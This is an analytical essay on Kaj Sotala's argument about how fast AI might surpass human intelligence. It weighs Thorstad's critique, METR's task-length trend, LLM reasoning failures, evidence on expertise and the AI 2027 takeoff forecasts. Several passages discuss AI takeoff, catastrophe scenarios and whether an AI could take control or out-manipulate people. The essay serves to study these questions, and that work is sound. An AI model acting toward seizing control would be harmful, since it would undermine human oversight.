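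In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence but questions how fast it could improve after that. He argues against the idea that self-improving AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. To show how demanding this idea is, he calculates how long a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take at different growth rates.

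| Pattern of growth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | almost 350 years |
| Doubling every two years | 20 years |
| Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion | less than 18 months |

In Bostrom's model, intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months, takes less time for each later doubling, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad warns that such growth seldom lasts. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous model from 1960 it became infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

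Thorstad therefore wants strong evidence for claims of sustained rapid growth, and does not accept that showing it is possible, or that nothing rules it out, is enough. Sotala's revised manuscript concluded only that nobody could rule out a fairly quick rise. The two are not discussing quite the same thing, since AI could transform the world without becoming a thousand times more intelligent than people, and it is unclear what that comparison would mean. But Thorstad is right that being unable to rule out an outcome is different from predicting it.

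He also argues that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Computer chips are a closer parallel to AI. Their capacity kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but over that period a given amount of research came to produce only one-eighteenth as much progress. The industry kept up the pace by using far more people and money.

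An eighteen-fold fall over 43 years is about 7% a year, so research effort had to grow by roughly that much annually to keep progress at the same pace. AI could supply that effort. Thorstad accepts that AI may think faster and remember more than human researchers, since his claim is about how much progress a fixed amount of research produces. The dispute is then over whether the supply of AI research can grow faster than good ideas become harder to find.

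A 2025 study by the evaluation group METR gives some idea of how quickly that supply has been improving. METR timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and worked out how long a task could be before AI models failed at it half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that rate it would grow a thousandfold in just under six years, which is much faster than doubling every two years but much slower than Bostrom's model.

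The length of a task is not a measure of intelligence, though. Thorstad also asks his opponents to show that the trend will last, and six years of steady doubling cannot show that. The work that AI cannot yet do also limits how much it can speed up a project. If AI did half of a project's work instantly and people did the other half at their usual pace, one step after another, the project would go only twice as fast.

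Sotala's predictions about data have held up less well. He thought that AI might both absorb vast datasets and learn from less data than humans need. Today's language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This is a shortcoming by Sotala's own measure of intelligence, under which a system is more intelligent if it can learn from fewer observations.

By 2025 Sotala himself doubted that scaling would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence, which by definition has to cope with real novelty. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, he argued that language models would need some new breakthrough to get there, and cited their failures on tasks that many schoolchildren could manage. He asked several models for the shortest solution to a small sliding puzzle. Claude 3.7 described pieces that vanished and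 reappeared, and GPT-4.5 said the minimum was 30 moves, when an online solver needed 15. But when Sotala began by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm, then wrote a program that found the 15-move answer.

Sotala found other failures when he wrote fiction with Claude. In one scene, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket, then later touched the object as if she were still wearing the jacket. Sotala suspected that the models often applied a familiar pattern without checking whether it made sense in context. In terms of Klein's account of expertise, the models seemed to recognize patterns without the mental simulation that experts use to check them.

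Sotala wrote that later success on the same tasks would not change his mind at all, since AI companies could easily train their models to do them. That is fair, but other evidence then has to settle the matter. It is also hard to tell an approach that can never generalise from one that generalises unreliably but is improving. Results in mathematics count against the pessimistic reading. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, and AlphaEvolve has improved on the best known solutions to several open problems. Nobody could have included those improved solutions in its training. The open problems were again ones where an automatic test could score each attempt.

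This matters for the 2017 argument because the fastest growth Sotala described depended on scaling up without any "genuinely new ideas". By 2025 he thought that even reaching the human level would take new ideas. Takeoff could still be fast if AI could find them quickly, which depends largely on whether AI can repeat successes like AlphaEvolve's with ideas that are harder to test.

### One climb, measured

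The time AI took to cross the human range in a single field, the game of Go, depends on the starting point chosen. In October 2017 DeepMind published its results for AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that began with random moves and learned without any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. That fits the "mere days or weeks" Sotala wrote of in the preprint.

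Programmers wrote the first Go programs in the late 1960s, and no program beat a professional player in an even game until AlphaGo did in 2015. AlphaGo Zero's three days of training came after nearly fifty years in which people looked for a method that worked. Go also provides unusually good feedback, so other fields may well take more time. However, the preprint described what might happen after AI reached the human level in general and could improve itself. AlphaGo Zero improved its own play, but people had designed the way it learned. A system that could produce its own successor might shorten the gaps between versions, but each successor would still need computing power, training and tests.

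## The method as a model for takeoff forecasts, and its reception

No one has yet observed a complete AI takeoff, so forecasters have to use evidence from other subjects, and Sotala used psychology. Others could apply his method to another ability in five steps.

1. Define the capability in a way that covers both people and machines.
2. Find out what produces it in people.
3. Identify what limits people.
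4. Ask whether AI would share that limit.
5. Conclude only what the answer supports.

Working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one moment, is a good test case for the method. The capability in question is prediction, as Sotala defines it. People predict partly by mental simulation, and working memory may limit their simulations to about three causal factors.

Sotala adds evidence from research on teaching. Students who are fairly good at each part of a task may still fail when they have to combine them. A piano teacher may therefore have pupils practise the right hand alone, then the left, before using both together. Child prodigies, who reach an adult professional's standard before adolescence, tend to have exceptional working memories.

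Sotala warns that human working memory is not the same as computer memory, so at the fourth step, the enormous memories of computers don't by themselves show that AI would escape the limit. He does give some evidence that hardware matters. Brain size, as measured by scans, has an average correlation of about 0.4 with general mental ability, which would account for about 16% of the differences between people.

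Language models show why the warning is useful. They can process a whole book at once, but may not use all the information in it. When Sotala wrote fiction with Claude, it lost track of where a character had left her jacket, although the earlier scene was presumably still in the model's input.

AI need not share the human limit of three factors, because nothing about a computer fixes the number at three. But exceeding that limit may take better algorithms as well as more hardware, and the absence of a fixed limit does not show that AI will handle thirty factors, or that it will do so by any particular date.

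### What the method leaves open

Sotala's method is good at removing assumptions. Someone who thinks that AI must stall near the human level or take decades to pass it needs a reason other than the human limits Sotala examined.

That is enough to justify some preparation. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that certain measures, such as agreements to share power after the arrival of human-level AI, are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion begins. It makes sense to start on those that require few resources even if nobody can say how likely a fast takeoff is. Measures that require more resources are harder to justify without a probability, which the method does not provide.

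Sotala's argument does not provide a rate either. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues similarly against Bostrom that even if all humans fall within a narrow band of possible intelligence, it does not follow that AI will cross that band in days or weeks. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad objects that many of Bostrom's examples plausibly describe AI improving rapidly but give no evidence that it will. Sotala's illustration of parallel streams of attention is open to the same objection.

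To estimate the rate of progress, a forecaster needs to know how much progress a given amount of research produces and how fast the supply of research is growing. Bostrom attempted such an estimate, claiming that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of systems every 18 months, which would mean that a more intelligent designer could double it sooner. Thorstad thinks this claim rests on a misunderstanding, because the chip industry kept up its doublings only by greatly expanding its research. Studies of human experts, such as firefighters and chess players, cannot settle this dispute.

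The method is also biased in AI's favour, because it compares AI with people only on human limitations. A forecaster who looked only at these would miss that language models need far more text than a child hears while learning to talk. Anyone who reuses the method should therefore also look for limitations that AI has and people don't.

In another respect it may underrate AI, because a company can run thousands of copies of its best AI model, while a hospital cannot copy its best surgeon. Sotala discussed copying in a 2012 paper, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. Copying plays little part in the 2017 argument because, under his definition, a thousand copies that each learn as slowly as the original do not count as more intelligent.

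Sotala acknowledges one large omission, the other technology that would exist by the time a general AI arrived. He takes the point from Brian Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. If developers can build a general AI, they will already have built many sophisticated narrower systems. Some of these could help people detect a general AI and respond to it. Others, such as tools that profile people to manipulate them, would already be in use, so a new AI that was good at manipulation might have less of an advantage.

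Whether an AI counts as superhuman depends partly on the tools available to the people it is compared with. Sotala compares AI with people who can keep about three factors in mind, but by the time such an AI exists, those people might have software that weighs hundreds. An AI could easily beat any unaided expert and still have only a small lead over an expert with good tools. The comparison with well-equipped experts is the relevant one for predicting whether AI could take control.

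### How good the evidence about people is

Sotala claims that superforecasters made more accurate predictions than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data, but he warns in a footnote that the evidence is thin. David Ignatius, a journalist at *The Washington Post*, wrote in 2013 that "a participant in the project" had told him superforecasters did about 30% better than the average analyst. The intelligence agencies neither confirmed nor denied the claim, and Tetlock said he believed it.

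Later work cast further doubt on the claim. In 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence on top forecasters and experts, including a comparison between the Good Judgment Project and a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies. The project's best forecasts were more accurate, but much of the advantage seems to have come from the formula used to combine individual forecasts. When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the intelligence analysts.

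Sotala's argument about simulation doesn't depend on this claim. It relies on the superforecasters' lead over other volunteers, for which the evidence is much better. The comparison with analysts mattered mainly because most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects they were asked about, which suggested that a good way of thinking could make up for missing expertise. A tie between amateurs and analysts with secret information would still be some evidence for that.

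Sotala also reports that the project's best methods for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86% of daily forecasts. This is hard to interpret without knowing how well a much simpler method would have done. One question was whether Greece would remain in the European Union until June 2012, and another was whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by September 2011. Someone who always predicted no change would have been right about both.

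Newer research on elite performers is relevant to the second step, which concerns what produces ability in people. In 2019 Brooke Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated Ericsson's best-known study, in which the best violin students had practised more than the good ones. This time both groups had practised for about 11,000 hours by the age of 20, and the least accomplished group for about 6,000. Practice still distinguished the weakest group from the other two, but it did not explain why the best students were better than the good ones.

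That changes little in Sotala's argument, because he never claimed that practice explains most differences in skill. He thought research on deliberate practice applied mainly to fields with objective standards, such as chess and ballet, where experts can eventually rely on specialised mental representations. He was more interested in fields that require general intelligence.

A second, more important result came in 2025, when Arne Güllich and colleagues, including Macnamara and Hambrick, reviewed evidence on nearly 35,000 top performers, among them Olympic athletes, chess players and Nobel laureates. They found that about 90% of the best young performers and the best adults were different people. Those who reached the very top as adults had often progressed more slowly at first and practised several disciplines.

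Sotala used child prodigies as evidence that some people learn much faster than others, and they are still good evidence of that. But if most prodigies do not become the best performers as adults, fast early learning is a poor guide to how capable someone will eventually become. Sotala's questions of how capable AI could become and how quickly may therefore need separate evidence, even where the evidence comes from people.

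The finding is limited because everyone in these groups was exceptional, and selecting for success can distort comparisons among them. For example, the shorter players on a basketball team may be more skilful than their taller teammates, because they would not have made the team otherwise. Similarly, early progress could be associated with later success in the general population even if it is not among champions.

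### Whether anyone can be an expert on takeoff

Research on expertise also applies to the people who make takeoff forecasts. Kahneman and Klein gave two conditions for trusting intuition, stable cues and good feedback, and takeoff forecasters have neither. They cannot practise on earlier takeoffs, and by the time they learn whether a forecast was right, it may be too late to use the lesson. Even an AI researcher with excellent intuitions about which experiment will work next month may have no comparable basis for an intuition about takeoff.

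Sotala's method lets a reader check each step separately and reject the conclusion if one fails, which is a good reason to prefer it to asking experts how fast they expect takeoff to be. However, the step from people to AI is a judgement about systems that did not yet exist, so the method reduces the forecast's reliance on intuition but does not remove it.

Forecasters can get some feedback by making shorter-term predictions. For instance, they might forecast how much AI will speed up a particular kind of research over the next six months, then compare the forecast with the result. A good record on such questions would be evidence that they understand the process, but it would not show that the same trends will hold once AI does most of the research.

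Sotala had applied expertise research to forecasters before. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Sotala used Shanteau's list of the conditions under which experts do well, such as repeated tasks, available feedback and problems that can be broken into parts, and found that predicting when human-level AI would arrive met few of them. Of the 95 such predictions they examined, more than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

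They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, as Shanteau's work would suggest. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that this was a mistake, because their data did not sort people into experts and non-experts. They had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. In *Academic Papers*, a list of his publications, Sotala thanks Grace for catching the error and adds that the overall conclusion "remains mostly unaffected."

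The argument from Shanteau's conditions is unaffected, since it never depended on that comparison, but the data that appeared to confirm it provided no support. Takeoff forecasts based on expertise research carry the same risk, because there are no past takeoffs to check them against, and a result that fits the theory may get less scrutiny than one that contradicts it.

### What changed between the two versions

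Sotala changed the paper enough after the preprint that anyone citing it for a claim about speed needs to specify which version.

| Subject | Preprint | Revised manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | No formal definition | Predicting, from few observations, which actions bring the most reward |
| What AI learns | Mental representations roughly like an expert's | Models, at least some of them similar to an expert's representations |
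| How far AI could go | Limits on prediction set little meaningful upper bound | A reasonable chance of substantially outperforming people in many fields |
| How quickly | No practical minimum time; takeover within days or weeks remains plausible | Depends on algorithms and hardware; potentially very fast if scaling up is enough |

The new definition supplies the first step of the method. The preprint lacks it, and moves from firefighters and chess players to AI without identifying the single ability they all have.

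The choice of definition also affects how learners compare. In a passage of the preprint that the revised manuscript omits, Sotala noted that versions of AlphaGo had trained for perhaps a year in total, while Lee Sedol had been a professional since 1995. He suggested that a twenty-fold advantage in learning speed could matter greatly in new situations. AlphaGo did learn faster in calendar time, but it studied far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. Lee was therefore far ahead under the later definition, which favors learning from few observations.

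Both measures matter for takeoff. An AI that needs a million examples can still learn in a day if it can generate them itself, as a Go program can, but it will learn slowly if each example requires a clinical trial.

While other changes made the argument more cautious, Sotala became slightly more confident in one claim. He wrote in the preprint that advances in software engineering "might be doable" through mostly theoretical and mathematical research, and in the revised manuscript that advances in algorithms "seem doable" that way. This is one of the weaker claims in the paper, given how much AI research depends on experiments.

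The revised manuscript no longer mentions a takeoff lasting days or weeks, but it does not reject the possibility. Sotala thanks two anonymous reviewers for their comments but does not say which changes they prompted. Regardless, the revised conclusion is better, because naming days or weeks encourages readers to treat a gap in knowledge as a forecast.

### Reception and later forecasts

The paper seems to have attracted little detailed discussion. Sotala mentioned it in a comment on a 2017 review of the year's AI safety research by a writer known as Larks, describing it as a "somewhat revised and peer-reviewed" version of earlier work. The most developed criticisms of fast takeoff, including Thorstad's, address Bostrom's arguments instead.

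Sotala relied less on takeoff speed in a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, which described several ways AI could cause a catastrophe, some of which don't require a rapid takeoff. For example, people might gradually hand over power to AI systems because they find them useful.

More recent forecasters have used differences between people in another way, to measure how far AI has to go. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, came with a separate takeoff forecast. One of the forecast's milestones is an AI that matches the best human AI researcher but works faster and runs in many copies. A later milestone, a "superintelligent AI researcher", surpasses the best human researcher by about twice as much as the best surpasses a typical researcher at a leading AI company.

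To estimate how long each step takes, the forecasters ask how long people would need without AI's help, then adjust for how much AI speeds up the work. If a step would take people 20 years and AI makes research 25 times faster, the step would take less than ten months. The differences between researchers define how far AI must advance, but how fast it advances depends on these two estimates, which both involve a great deal of judgement.

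Even the distance depends on whether one measures the gap between typical and best researchers as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a typical researcher produces one unit of work and the best produces ten. If the gap is a difference, it is nine units, and an AI two gaps above the best researcher produces 28 units, or 2.8 times as much as the best. If the gap is a ratio, it is tenfold, and an AI two gaps above the best researcher is a hundred times as productive as the best.

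The AI Futures Model, which some of the same forecasters released in late 2025, gives a larger role to "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. It uses estimates of the gap in taste between the best and typical researchers to estimate how much improved taste would speed up AI research. This emphasis on taste resembles Sotala's remark that theorem-proving programs could identify valid steps but not which ones were worth taking, though there is no sign that his paper influenced either forecast.

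Research taste is closer to what drives takeoff than the size of a firefighter's mental simulation, so it is a better input to a forecast, but it is hard to measure. A famous researcher may have better colleagues, more computing power and first choice of projects, and outsiders can mistake these advantages for taste. A fairer test would give researchers of different standing the same computing budget and the same open problem, and compare their progress.
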